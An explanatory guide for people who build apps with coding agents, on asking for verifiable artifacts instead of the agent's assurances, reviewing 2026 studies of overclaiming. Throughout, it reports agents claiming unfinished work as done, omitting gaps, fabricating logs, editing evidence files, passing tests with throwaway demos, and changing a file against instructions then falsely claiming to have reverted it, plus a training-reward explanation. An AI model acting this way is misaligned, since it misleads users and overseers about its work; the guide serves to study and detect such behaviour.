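# Asking a coding agent for verifiable evidence instead of assurances

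## What a coding agent says it did and what it leaves on record

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software by editing files and running commands over many steps. The person using it, called the builder, types an instruction in ordinary language and gets back an app with a few sentences on what the agent did. Web platforms now sell this service to people who have never written code. These builders cannot judge the work by reading the files, so they often have only the agent's description to go by.

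A claim is a statement by the agent about its work that could be true or false, such as "the form now saves". An artifact is anything someone offers as evidence for a claim, such as a screenshot, a recording of the app in use, a log, a test result, or a listing of what the database holds. Asking for verifiable evidence means asking for artifacts in addition to the agent's claims.

### The session, the transcript and the report

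In *Agentic manual testing*, the software developer Simon Willison defines a coding agent by its ability to run the code it writes. An agent can start the program, read the error message and try again, while a chatbot without that ability leaves the user to run and fix the code.

*How Claude Code works*, a manual page for the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, divides a session into three overlapping phases in which the agent gathers context, takes action and verifies the result. The agent repeats these phases until it treats the task as complete. For example, it might be asked to fix some failing tests. A test is a small program that runs part of the software and checks the result against an expected one. The agent might run the tests to see which fail, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. A single instruction can lead to dozens of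 actions, and the agent chooses each one based on what the last one returned.

The agent also chooses when to stop. Anthropic warns in its guide to good practice that Claude Code stops when the work looks done, and that it has no other signal unless the builder supplies a check it can run.

A session leaves a transcript, which holds the messages on both sides, the commands the agent ran and what those commands returned. Claude Code saves it as a plain text file on the builder's own computer. The agent's report is separate from this record. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a report as the agent's complete account of its work at a particular point in the conversation, and a claim as a checkable statement within it. The agent writes the report as it writes any other text, and it can include a sentence the transcript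 doesn't support. The paper compares several hundred claims by coding agents with the records of the sessions in which they occurred. In one of its samples, more than a third of the reports had at least one false or unsupported claim.

When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in at once, Claude Code replaces it with a summary, and any helper agents also return summaries of their part of the work. After a long session, the agent may well be writing its report from these summaries.

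The accuracy of an agent's report is separate from the quality of its work. An agent can truthfully describe a job it left unfinished and, as Yang and colleagues point out, misreport one that succeeded. The transcript also needs some care because it includes the agent's own remarks. "The form works" is as much a claim halfway through a session as it is in the closing report. The useful lines are the commands and the output the machine returned.

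### The parts of an app and its two copies

Most small web apps have the same few parts. The screen is what the visitor sees in a browser, including pages, boxes and buttons. A program on a server (a computer somewhere else) receives what the visitor sends and processes it. The database stores whatever has to last in tables much like spreadsheets, with one row for each customer, order or message. Many apps also use other companies' services over the internet, for example to send an email or take a card payment.

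Lovable, a platform where people build apps by describing them, calls the small programs on the server "edge functions", the layout of the tables the "schema", and the places for uploaded files "storage buckets". The rules about who may see or change which rows are called "row-level security policies".

A message from a contact form goes from the screen to the server, then to the database, and perhaps then to an email service that alerts the owner. It can get lost at any step, and only the first step is visible.

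An app under construction also exists in two copies. The builder and agent work in the preview, and real users reach the live version. On Lovable, the preview runs the latest work, while the live version is a snapshot that changes only when the builder publishes. A form that works in the preview on Monday can therefore still be missing from the live version on Friday.

Whether an app's preview and published copies share a database depends on the platform, and this affects what a trial message can show. Lovable's preview and published app use the same data, so a trial message lands among the real ones. Some Lovable projects had separate test and live databases for a time, but Lovable set 23 October 2026 as the end date for that arrangement. It also warned the builders of those projects that publishing copies the database's structure but not its rows.

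Replit's *Development and production* describes the opposite design, in which every app has two databases. The agent can edit the development database, which the builder uses while building, but not the production database, which serves the published app. A message sent from the Replit workspace goes to the development database, so it isn't evidence about the production database. A third platform, Base44, lets the builder choose. According to its *Testing your data*, customers on a high enough plan can turn on separate test records for the preview, but the published app always uses production data.

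### What "done" can mean

A user might make a small request, such as "Add a contact form to my site that saves the messages." A few minutes later, the agent answers that it is done and that the form now saves messages. The agent could give that answer in four quite different situations.

In the weakest case, the agent has only written the code. It has added the boxes and the button to the page, a function to the server and a table to the database design, but nobody has run any of it. In one such case, which Yang and colleagues trace through its records, a user complained of errors about missing database tables. The agent added instructions to create the tables at start-up and assured the user that they would exist before any other part of the program looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent looked at its routine again only after the user objected.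 The routine was discarding every instruction it should have carried out, because each began with a comment (a note in the code for human readers).

A stronger meaning is that the code has run. The agent has built the program (turned the source files into something that can run) or started it without an error, and perhaps some tests have passed. This rules out many faults, but the check may have covered only part of what the builder asked for. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, a user wanted a drop-down list of domains on a page. The agent changed one form and the program behind it, the build passed, and the agent reported that all changes were in place. But the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still had plain text boxes. The same mistake could happen on a site with a contact page and a second, smaller form at the foot of every page. Willison adds that anyone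 who has worked with automated tests has seen all of them pass while the program crashed on starting or failed to display a crucial part of the screen.

Next, a person, or the agent driving a browser, may have opened the page, typed a name and a message, pressed the button and seen a thank-you note appear. Agents do not always do this before reporting. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives the example of a request for a like button, where the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and "hands back something it believes works", leaving the user to try the button. Lovable tells its users to click every button and submit their forms in the preview, though its agent can also do this in a real browser and describe what it finds. The contact form's thank-you note is weak evidence, because the page can display it even if the server has stored nothing, as may happen with an unfinished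 form.

The meaning that matches the request is that the messages are in the database, and that somebody has confirmed this by sending one through the form and finding a row in the table with the same words. Replit recommends this check to builders who are unsure which database their app uses. They create something in the published app, such as a new account or order, and look for it in the production database. The check doesn't require reading any code.

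Even a row in a table is evidence only about the copy of the app that produced it. In a third case from Yang and colleagues, an agent sent off a fix and reported that the production system was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it had tested an earlier version of the software. Later checks found the old program still running and the new build not yet started. In a fourth case, the agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but the upload had gone to a different place from the one where the user's request was waiting. The same mistake could happen with the contact form if a test message arrives from the preview while the live site still has no form.

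An agent that answers "done" after only writing the code means it as programmers sometimes do, but the builder understands it in another sense. The builder can usually tell from the transcript which sense applies, because if the agent checked the messages table, the transcript contains the command it ran and the output.

### Where the advice comes from

The idea that a coding agent should back up its account of its work is about as old as commercial coding agents. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex*, published at the agent's launch in May 2025, promised that Codex would provide "verifiable evidence of its actions" by citing terminal logs (the text that commands print as they run) and test outputs, so users could trace each step of the task.

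Some programmers wrote the demand for evidence into their agents' instructions. *Verification Before Completion*, on skills.sh, reproduces the developer Jesse Vincent's rule "Evidence before claims, always", which forbids an agent to say that a check passes unless it has just run the check and read the full output. The rule is part of Superpowers, a collection of working methods for agents that Vincent packaged as a Claude Code add-on in October 2025, as Willison noted at the time.

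The fullest argument came that December from Willison (2025), in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*. He complains that junior engineers are using AI tools to produce huge untested changes and leaving their colleagues to find the faults. He requires two kinds of proof. Engineers must first test the change by hand and see it work, recording a video of the screen if that is hard to demonstrate. They must then include an automated test that fails if the change is removed. He thinks agents should complete the same two steps before a person looks at the work, and that the person remains responsible throughout because a computer cannot be held accountable.

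Anthropic's user guide, as of August 2026, tells people to have Claude "show evidence rather than asserting success", and lists test output, a command with what it returned, or a screenshot. Reviewing evidence takes less time than repeating the check, and it works for sessions that nobody watched. Anthropic's course page *Give Claude a feedback loop* turns this advice into a standing instruction to run the tests before reporting a task complete and to show the output. The literal output counts as evidence there because it comes from the tools that did the checking.

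"I tested the form and it works" is a claim, even if the agent types green ticks beside it. The output of a test run is an artifact, as is a screenshot of the page or a row copied from the messages table. An artifact can still be weak evidence, or show something other than what the agent says it shows, and text the agent copied out by hand may differ from the actual output. Partly for this reason, Willison built Showboat, a small tool that runs a command and records its output in one step, which makes it harder for an agent to record a result the command didn't produce.

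Nearly all of this advice is for engineers and assumes they can check the code themselves. OpenAI's announcement promised evidence but also called it essential that users review and validate all the code the agent produces before running it. An engineer who doubts a screenshot can open the files, but a builder who cannot read code has to rely on the artifact more than its inventors expected. Yang and colleagues make a related point about "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want and barely look at the resulting code. In that case, the agent's report may be the main basis for accepting the work.

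Anyone can still check an agent's work by using the app. One user discovered the missing tables by restarting the server, and another discovered the misplaced upload by noticing that the page for the original request still showed a conflict. Neither started by reading code, but both were developers and knew where to look.

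## How often reports of finished work are wrong

Several research groups tried in 2026 to measure how often a coding agent's report of its own work is false. Their main figures range from about 15% to about 80%, mostly because each group counted something different. One compared whole reports with the records behind them, another counted users' complaints, and two gave agents set tasks and then checked the agents' claims. Much of what they found is overclaiming, which means reporting work or success that the agent's own transcript contradicts or does not support.

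### Reports from real sessions

Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 coding-agent reports (37.24%). They drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a collection of coding-agent sessions that developers had agreed to make public, and took one report from each where they could. They excluded reports that fell outside their definition or that they could not classify. One researcher compared each remaining report with the conversation and tool output that came before it, and a second checked the result.

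Of those 162 reports, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. Most reports make several claims, though, so a report with one false claim may be accurate on everything else. In the 409 reports on which they tried out an automatic detector, the researchers could determine whether 2,356 claims were true, or nearly six per report.

The researchers marked a claim as unfaithful only if there was evidence against it or a specific part of it went beyond the records. The lack of a test wasn't enough. In one session, they accepted the agent's claim that an installation command had created a certain file, although the agent had never looked for the file, because the command normally creates it. In another, the agent reported a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the visitor moves down the page, but its saved code loaded more only after a click on a "Load more"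 button. A builder could catch that mistake by opening the page.

Yang and colleagues present 37.24% as a description of the sampled reports, not as an estimate for the whole collection. They couldn't resolve some claims because records were missing, but they kept the reports containing those claims in the total, so the true share in the sample could be higher. They also took one report per session regardless of its length, so a report from a long session was less likely to be selected than one from a short session.

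### What the false claims were about

Yang and colleagues studied the errors more closely by collecting disputes, in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 disputed claims. A few fit more than one category, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

In 235 of the claims (69.3%), the agent overstated its success. Most often, in 110 claims, it called a job complete when a required part was missing, as with the drop-down list that reached only one of a page's forms. In another 71, the feature failed under a condition the agent had said it would handle. One agent raised the default number of search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the serious findings, but the page still requested only 100 from the server. In the remaining group of 56, the agent treated a real but partial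 step as proof that the feature worked.

Another 45 claims (13.3%) misreported something the agent had observed. For example, an agent added four items to a to-do list of six and reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14. In 42 claims (12.4%), the agent gave a faulty technical explanation. One agent blamed a component for an app's silent audio, although nothing it had observed singled out that component. In the last 28 claims (8.3%), the agent had made a real change but misreported where. One user wanted an error message to appear on a particular card, but the agent changed a list on the Settings page and reported that the message would now show on the card.

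These shares come from a sample that includes a dispute only if the user noticed the problem and the agent conceded it. Users probably notice a missing feature more readily than a wrong explanation of a fault, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of all false claims than of those in the sample.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. They used a language model to find the episodes and a second pass to discard those that the conversation didn't support, which removed nearly half. Of the 16,118 episodes left, 22.58% involved an agent misreporting its own work, usually by announcing success too early. This share of complaints can't be converted into a share of sessions, because one session can contain several episodes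 and a false report that nobody objected to isn't counted.

Tang and colleagues also found that, from February 2025 to April 2026, complaints of all kinds became less frequent per user message, but the share about false reports rose. This doesn't show that agents made more false reports, because the share also grows if other faults, such as broken code, become rarer faster. When the group analysed agents in code editors separately from agents in a terminal (a text window for typing commands), the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

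The agents rarely corrected themselves unprompted. In the 1,504 episodes of all kinds with a resolution recorded in the log, the agent corrected itself unprompted in 2.99% and after the developer objected in 91.49%. The developer took over the work in the rest.

### What a challenge costs

Yang and colleagues traced what happened after the user's challenge in 286 cases. The median case took three further messages from the user and 5.57 minutes of recorded time. Some long cases raised the means to 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, and the slowest tenth took more than half an hour. The recorded time covers the agent's replies and commands but not the time users spent reading, thinking and trying the software between messages, so it understates how long a dispute takes them.

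The agent that reported "Done" after 225 passed tests and a misplaced upload shows how the effort accumulates. The upload was meant for a pull request, a proposal to add changes to a shared project. After the user objected, the agent checked where its work had gone and uploaded it again under the name it expected, but the pull request didn't change. It then discovered that it had been uploading to the project's main code repository, while the pull request drew on the contributor's own copy. It connected to that copy, uploaded the changes and confirmed that the pull request now included them without conflicts.

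Yang and colleagues also classified 40.28% of users' messages in these disputes as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions. The figure was still 30.71% after they left out each user's first objection. They didn't match the two sets by how well the software was working, so some of the dissatisfaction may have been about broken software rather than the false report.

### Reviews that stopped short

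In the studies of real sessions, researchers had to work out afterwards what the agent had and hadn't done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, set tasks in which they could measure this directly. Their test, OverclaimBench, gives an agent a folder of files to review. The five tasks are turning a software team's list of pending work into a planning brief, vetting a set of mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing server settings, and deciding whether a payments service is ready to launch. The files fit within the amount of text each model can take in at once, so no agent had to skip one for lack of room.

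The group tested 12 models, most of them 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The group counted a file as "touched" if the agent's tools had returned at least one line that appeared nowhere else in the folder. This standard is generous, since an agent could read one line of a long file and get credit for all of it. Even so, the agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%).

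A language model then sorted the incomplete runs by what the agent had told the user. Some agents admitted the gap. Others claimed to have read everything, or left the gap out of the report without making an explicit false claim. Smyth and colleagues call the last two kinds of report misleading, and these made up 622 of the 774 incomplete runs (80.4%), or about 55% of all 1,140 runs.

| Model | Runs | Incomplete | Claimed a full review | Left the gap out | Admitted the gap |
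|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100 | 82 | 28 | 46 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100 | 78 | 44 | 31 | 3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 100 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 60 | 31 | 8 | 21 |
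| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 60 | 35 | 5 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 67 | 42 | 15 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 57 | 42 | 5 | 10 |

Claude Opus 5 did best on this measure, misleading the user in 59% of its incomplete runs, and GPT-5.6 Luna did worst, at 96%. Grok 4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim, but it usually didn't mention what was unfinished. A user who looked only for false statements would have missed most of its misleading reports.

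The false claims also hid defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted one to four in each folder. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of them, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

In a separate experiment with six models, the group required the agent to use helper agents in some runs and prohibited them in others. Requiring helpers led to more complete reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent misled the user in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. For the Claude models, this share was higher than without helpers.

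The group made its tasks demanding, with large collections of files and defects spread across several files, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. It developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. These rates are for long, tedious reviews, and the rate for a small job could be much lower.

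### Building from a written request

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the builder's situation. The researchers gave coding agents a written request for a working product, in this case an AI agent for a particular job, such as translating scientific PDFs or answering questions about a database. In the ten tasks that started from an empty folder, the coding agent could see two example cases, and the researchers tested the finished product on six hidden ones. Five models each attempted all ten tasks. Their 50 products scored an average of 11.2 out of 100 on the hidden cases, and 20 scored zero.

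The researchers also compared the agents' final reports with the records of the work. The denominators need some care because not every agent wrote a report and not every report claimed success:

- In the tasks that started from nothing, 42 of the 50 runs ended with a report. Of these, 23 claimed completion, and the records contradicted 6.
- In 25 further runs, the agent had to improve an existing product. Nineteen ended with a report, 17 claimed completion, and the records contradicted 3.

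That makes 9 contradicted reports out of 61, or about 15%. Among the 40 reports of completed work, the rate was 22.5%. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure.

In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both examples, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. In another, Qwen3.6 called its web research tool complete and validated, with all citations working. One round earlier, it had received feedback that both examples scored 5 points out of 100 and that no citations matched.

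Wang and colleagues' figure is lower than the 37.24% from real sessions partly because their rule is stricter. They counted a report as wrong only if the records contradicted it, while Yang and colleagues also counted claims that went further than the records. Wang and colleagues also didn't count a report as wrong because the product failed the hidden cases. Eleven of the products built from nothing scored at least 90 on the examples by the end of development but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One of them, a database tool, recognised requests by phrases copied from its two examples, so it failed to recognise five of the six hidden requests and stopped almost immediately. An agent that reported success on both examples would have been telling the truth, even though the tool didn't work.

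Wang and colleagues also report on 33 runs in which a coding agent added features to an existing product and delivered the result. In 13 of those runs, the product later reported outcomes that its own records contradicted. These false claims came from the running product, not from the coding agent. They matter most to people who commission AI agents, because the finished product may need the same checks as the coding agent.

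### What the companies publish about their own models

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran and the risks they found. Some of these cards now cover false reports of finished work. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for false completion claims. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic also acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from helper agents without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding sessions.

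One set of figures suggests a large improvement. According to Digital Applied's (2026) walkthrough of Anthropic's card for Fable 5, Anthropic asked its models to summarise a coding session in which tests had failed and features were missing. Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 3.7% for Opus 4.8 and 4.6% for Fable 5.

In OverclaimBench, the same Fable 5 misled the user in 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews. The results are compatible because the tests are different. In Anthropic's test, the session includes the failures, and an honest summary has to mention them. An agent that skips a file gets no error message, so it has to keep track of what it hasn't done to report honestly. If this explains the difference, a builder can trust a recent model's account of a failed test more than its claim to have covered everything. Nobody has tested that directly, and the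 low figures come from Anthropic testing its own products.

Newer models may do better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Those flags cover misaligned behaviour in general, so false reports of finished work may not have fallen as much. A few days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

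### Why training may reward the appearance of completion

Agents may overclaim because of how they are trained, though none of these studies tested this explanation. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, its developers train it further through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the better attempts are rewarded. The reward depends on what the grader can see, whether the grader is a person, a test or another model. If the grader reads a confident final report without checking the work, a report that admits a gap may score lower than one that claims to be complete, and the model would then learn to claim completion. Smyth and colleagues suggest this explanation. Tang and colleagues similarly propose that current rewards favour correct code and answers that sound complete, because honest reporting is harder to measure.

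A second version of the hypothesis applies even when the grader is careful. If the training tasks are easy enough that the model always does the work it reports, the reward never distinguishes doing the work from saying it is done. The difference appears only later, when a long task makes the work harder but the claim is still as easy to make.

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by an earlier model, o3, to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues cite a system trained to predict what a computer would return, which learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. The assurances raised its scores from AI judges but didn't make the predictions more accurate. Smyth and colleagues also report that METR, which tests AI models, found cheating concentrated in its hardest tasks. That fits the idea that agents overclaim when the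 real work takes more effort.

OpenAI responded to the problem in o3 by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. Smyth and colleagues think a narrow correction like this can't outweigh pressure present throughout training. But one would expect the same result if something other than the reward caused the problem.

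Some false reports may be ordinary mistakes. An agent can read too much into a passing check, or lose track of what it did during a long session. Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause from the log for about 48% of the false reports in their data. The measurements compare what the agent claimed with what it did, so they don't depend on whether it intended to deceive. The cause does matter for the remedy, because if it is training, telling an agent to be honest may help less than giving it a check it has to pass.

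### How far the figures apply to people who cannot code

None of these groups set out to study people who build apps without reading code, and each figure carries over to them differently.

The figure from Yang and colleagues' random sample is probably the best guide, because it doesn't depend on users noticing errors. But the sessions come from developers on public projects who chose to share their logs, and the collection may miss sessions whose work the developer abandoned. Non-coders might get more false reports if their vaguer requests leave more for the agent to assume, or fewer if they ask for simpler things, and the studies don't settle which. Some of the errors would also matter less to them. A wrong explanation of a fault does little harm unless they use it to decide what to ask for next, but a false claim that a feature is finished affects coders and non-coders alike.

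Complaint counts are a poor measure of how often a coding agent makes false reports to builders who can't read code. These builders can object only to what shows up in the app, so a study like Tang and colleagues' would find fewer false reports in their sessions even if the agent made just as many.

OverclaimBench is a poor guide to small requests like adding a contact form, which involves a few files. It is a better guide to requests like "check my whole app for security problems before I launch", which closely resemble two of its tasks. Builders without coding skills have good reason to make such requests, and they can check little of the result by using the app. In AgentSWE, the written request and the few examples resemble how a builder works, but the products were much harder to build than a typical small web app, and the 15% figure is based on nine reports.

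A builder can usually believe an agent that admits something is unfinished, since the records contradicted none of the 21 such reports in AgentSWE, although that is a small number. An agent's claim that everything is finished is worth checking every time, especially after a long or repetitive job. Asking the agent whether it covered everything isn't much of a check. Smyth and colleagues told every agent to report how it had scoped its review, and more than half of all runs still ended with a misleading report.

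## How to judge whether an artifact supports a claim

To decide how far to trust an artifact, a builder can start by making the agent's claim specific enough to check. For example, "the form works" could become "a message sent from the live site reaches the messages table," which names a place and a result. The builder can then ask how the artifact might mislead, who could have altered it, and whether a broken form would have produced the same artifact.

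### Five ways an artifact can mislead

An artifact may be invented, staged, misplaced, selected or too narrow. This is the author's own grouping, meant to help a builder see what could be wrong with an artifact such as a screenshot. Yang and colleagues instead sorted agents' claims by what was wrong with them.

An invented artifact records something that never happened, such as the output of a command nobody ran. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched 16,586 GitHub problem reports about coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures by hand. They labelled 53 of these as fabrication, where the agent forged evidence such as a log, and 86 as deception, where the agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had. In one incident, an agent crashed a program and then produced a false history of code changes that put the blame elsewhere. The counts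 cover only reported failures, so they don't show how often agents do this. The labels also don't imply that the agents intended to deceive anyone.

A staged artifact is a true record of a feature running on prepared material. Suppose the contact form comes with a page where the owner reads messages, and the agent has filled that page with three messages from made-up customers. A screenshot of the page is genuine, but the page may have no connection to the database. Agents have ordinary reasons to use sample data, such as getting a layout right before the database exists, but it becomes a problem when nobody removes or mentions it. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes a more elaborate case, in which agents had to write a software library, a set of functions for other programs to use. When the agents had the tests to work against, they passed them by writing the tested results into a throwaway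 demonstration, and the library itself was unused or missing.

A misplaced artifact is genuine but concerns another version of the software or another place. The "deployed and healthy" report that Yang and colleagues traced relied on a real health check of the version before the fix. The mismatch was visible in the result, which named an older commit (a saved version of the code with its own identifier). A builder who can't read code can still ask which commit contains the fix and which commit the result names, and compare the two.

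Comparing times can also show that an artifact doesn't support a claim. In another session, an agent reported that a fix was "already on that PR", meaning the pull request the user had asked about. The project had accepted that pull request over an hour before the agent created the fix, so the accepted version couldn't have included it. Yang and colleagues classified 339 disputed claims. In 12 of them, the agent credited real work or results to the wrong version, and in another 13 to the wrong object, such as a different page or service.

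A selected artifact is one success out of several tries, shown without the failures. If a form saves a message on two tries out of five, a screenshot of one good try is accurate but misleading. Selection can also happen inside a single output. In one of the sessions, an agent ran Biome, a code checker, and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". One line remained, recording that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error. Biome can print the same line alongside error messages, so the line was evidence only that the check had run.

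*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that deleting an agent's workspace (the folder it works in) and asking the same model to try again removes the evidence of why the first attempt failed. A builder can ask how many attempts the agent made and request the full result of each one.

An artifact can also be genuine, current and fairly chosen, but too narrow for the claim. One agent rebuilt an add-on for a program called OpenCode and started it outside OpenCode, with a stand-in for the program it had to connect to. The add-on started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it should start normally. On the user's next try, it hung. Yang and colleagues suggest that an honest report would have given the result with the stand-in and said that starting inside OpenCode remained to be checked. A picture of the contact form's thank-you note is too narrow in the same way.

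Narrow and misplaced artifacts probably deserve more of a builder's attention than invented ones. Most of the disputed claims overstated success, and Yang and colleagues note that these claims appeared alongside real edits, checks and uploads. Convincing inventions may go unnoticed and so never be disputed, but asking what a check ran on and what it left out is still usually more productive than asking whether it is fake.

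### Who holds the record

Artifacts also differ in how easily the agent could have changed them. The table ranks them from the record the agent controls completely to the one it controls least, with an example of each for the contact form.

| Who holds the record | Example | What the agent still controls |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, in its own words | "I sent a test message and it saved" | Everything |
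| The agent, in a file it wrote | A summary document with results typed into it | Everything in the file |
| A tool in the agent's workspace that captures output | The output of a command that lists the messages table | Which command ran, on which copy of the app, and how much of the output the builder sees |
| An outside service | The email service's own list of alerts sent to the owner | What the app sends to the service, but not the list |
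| The builder | The builder's own message, sent from a phone and then found in the live table | The app itself |

An agent's description of an artifact belongs in the top row. In one incident that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, a developer told an agent to add new code without modifying anything else. The agent changed a configuration file anyway. When the developer objected, the agent claimed that it had undone the change and that a comparison of the files showed no differences, but the differences were still there. To check that claim, the developer would have had to see the comparison itself.

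It can be hard to tell a file the agent wrote from output a tool captured. In *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they’ve built*, Willison (2026) says that agents have cheated with Showboat, his tool for recording commands and their output in a plain text document. Agents sometimes edit the document directly, so the results in it may not be the ones the commands returned. A builder can ask for the matching commands and output from the transcript. Showboat can also rerun the recorded commands and compare the results, though Willison isn't entirely convinced by the design of that feature.

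When two records disagree, the one closer to what it describes is usually better evidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people supervise an agent that was ordering food in a web browser. One participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held two.

A record's place in this order mainly indicates how much the builder has to worry that the agent made it up. It doesn't settle whether the record covers the right version or enough of the claim. The healthy result in the production case came from a real check, but that check was of the old program. An email service's list can prove that an alert went out, but the form that sent it could still have failed to save the message. A service counts as outside only if the agent can't access it. If the builder has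 given the agent the password or access key to a payment account, the agent may be able to create records there.

A record of stored data is not always better evidence than a screenshot. *StructAgent* (2026) describes four hand-reviewed cases in which the two kinds of check disagreed about whether an agent had completed a computer task. In some, the screen looked right, and the failure was visible only in a file, a program's output or the application's stored state. In others, the check on stored data had matched the wrong signal or missed a confirmation that had just appeared on the screen. The same researchers had an AI judge choose the most credible of five attempts at each task. Its choices were close to random or worse until it received records such as the contents of spreadsheet cells. The researchers concluded that the judge was limited by its evidence, not its reasoning. A builder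 who is unsure about a screenshot will probably gain more from asking for another kind of record than from studying the picture longer.

### Whether a broken feature would look the same

The most useful question about an artifact is how likely it would be if the feature were broken. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, turns this question into a calculation. It gives the chance that a feature is broken once the artifact has appeared, where the vertical bar means "given":

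P(broken | artifact) = P(artifact | broken) × P(broken) ÷ [P(artifact | broken) × P(broken) + P(artifact | working) × P(working)]

The following numbers are assumptions for illustration, since no one has measured how often broken contact forms produce good screenshots. Suppose a third of the features that agents announce as finished are broken, and a good screenshot appears for 95% of working features and 60% of broken ones. Out of 300 features, 190 of the 200 working ones and 60 of the 100 broken ones would have a good screenshot. So 60 of the 250 features with a good screenshot are broken, which means that seeing one lowers the chance of a fault from 33% to 24%.

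A stricter check gives stronger evidence that a feature works. Suppose working features pass it 95% of the time, as before, but only 5% of broken ones do. Then 5 broken features and 190 working ones pass, so a feature that passes has a 5 in 195, or 2.6%, chance of being broken. The improvement over the first artifact comes entirely from fewer broken features passing.

One way to make a check strict is to send a fresh input, a value the builder makes up at the moment of checking. If the builder sends "purple heron 417" from the live site and finds it in the live database, the result can't be explained by sample data or by messages from an earlier version. A few broken forms might still pass, such as ones that save short messages but lose long ones.

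The starting figure also matters, and it is the hardest one to know. Yang and colleagues' error rate can't substitute for it, because they counted whole reports rather than features. The table repeats the calculation for other starting figures.

| Chance of a fault beforehand | After the screenshot | After the strict check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 0.6% |
| 33% | 24% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 39% | 5% |

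A builder who has no idea whether a feature works and then applies the strict check ends up with less doubt than one who starts out 90% confident and looks at a screenshot. Making the check stricter is therefore usually a better use of effort than estimating how reliable the agent is.

With the same assumptions, a missing screenshot would be more informative than a good one. The agent would fail to produce the screenshot for 40 of the broken features and 10 of the working ones, so a missing one would raise the chance of a fault from 33% to 80%. A builder should take an agent's failure to produce a simple artifact seriously, even though success would have been only weak evidence that the feature works.

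An artifact that is equally likely whether or not the work has a fault doesn't change the chance of a fault. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) gives an example from Django, a set of tools for building websites. Programs often hold text for a moment before sending it on, and a "flush" command is meant to send it at once, but Django's version didn't. One AI model repaired the command. Another made the program flush whenever it wrote anything, but the command itself still didn't work. The project's own check tested only whether a flush had happened at some point, so the original code failed and both repairs passed, as did the official fix.

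The check could therefore distinguish a repair from no repair, but not the good repair from the bad one. Gao argues that a decision based only on these results must be the same for both repairs, because the results are the same. When he cleared the record of earlier flushes before giving the command, the check failed the bad repair and passed the good one. The bad repair also crashed on a type of output that had worked before. This is one fault in one project, so it can't show how often such faults occur, but the remedy also applies to a contact form. The builder clears the table, or at least notes what is already in it, before sending the new message.

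A second screenshot of the same case adds very little, and even ten would be hardly better than one, because a form that displays a thank-you note without saving the message will do so every time. If 59 of the 60 broken features and 189 of the 190 working ones produce the second screenshot, the chance of a fault stays at 24%. If the second screenshot were independent evidence, only 36 of the broken features and about 180 of the working ones would produce it, and the chance of a fault would drop to 17%.

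An artifact from a different part of the app is stronger evidence. Suppose the builder reloads the page where the owner reads messages, and the new message appears there for 12 of the 60 broken features and 180 of the 190 working ones. When the message appears, the chance that the feature is broken is 12 in 192, or about 6%.

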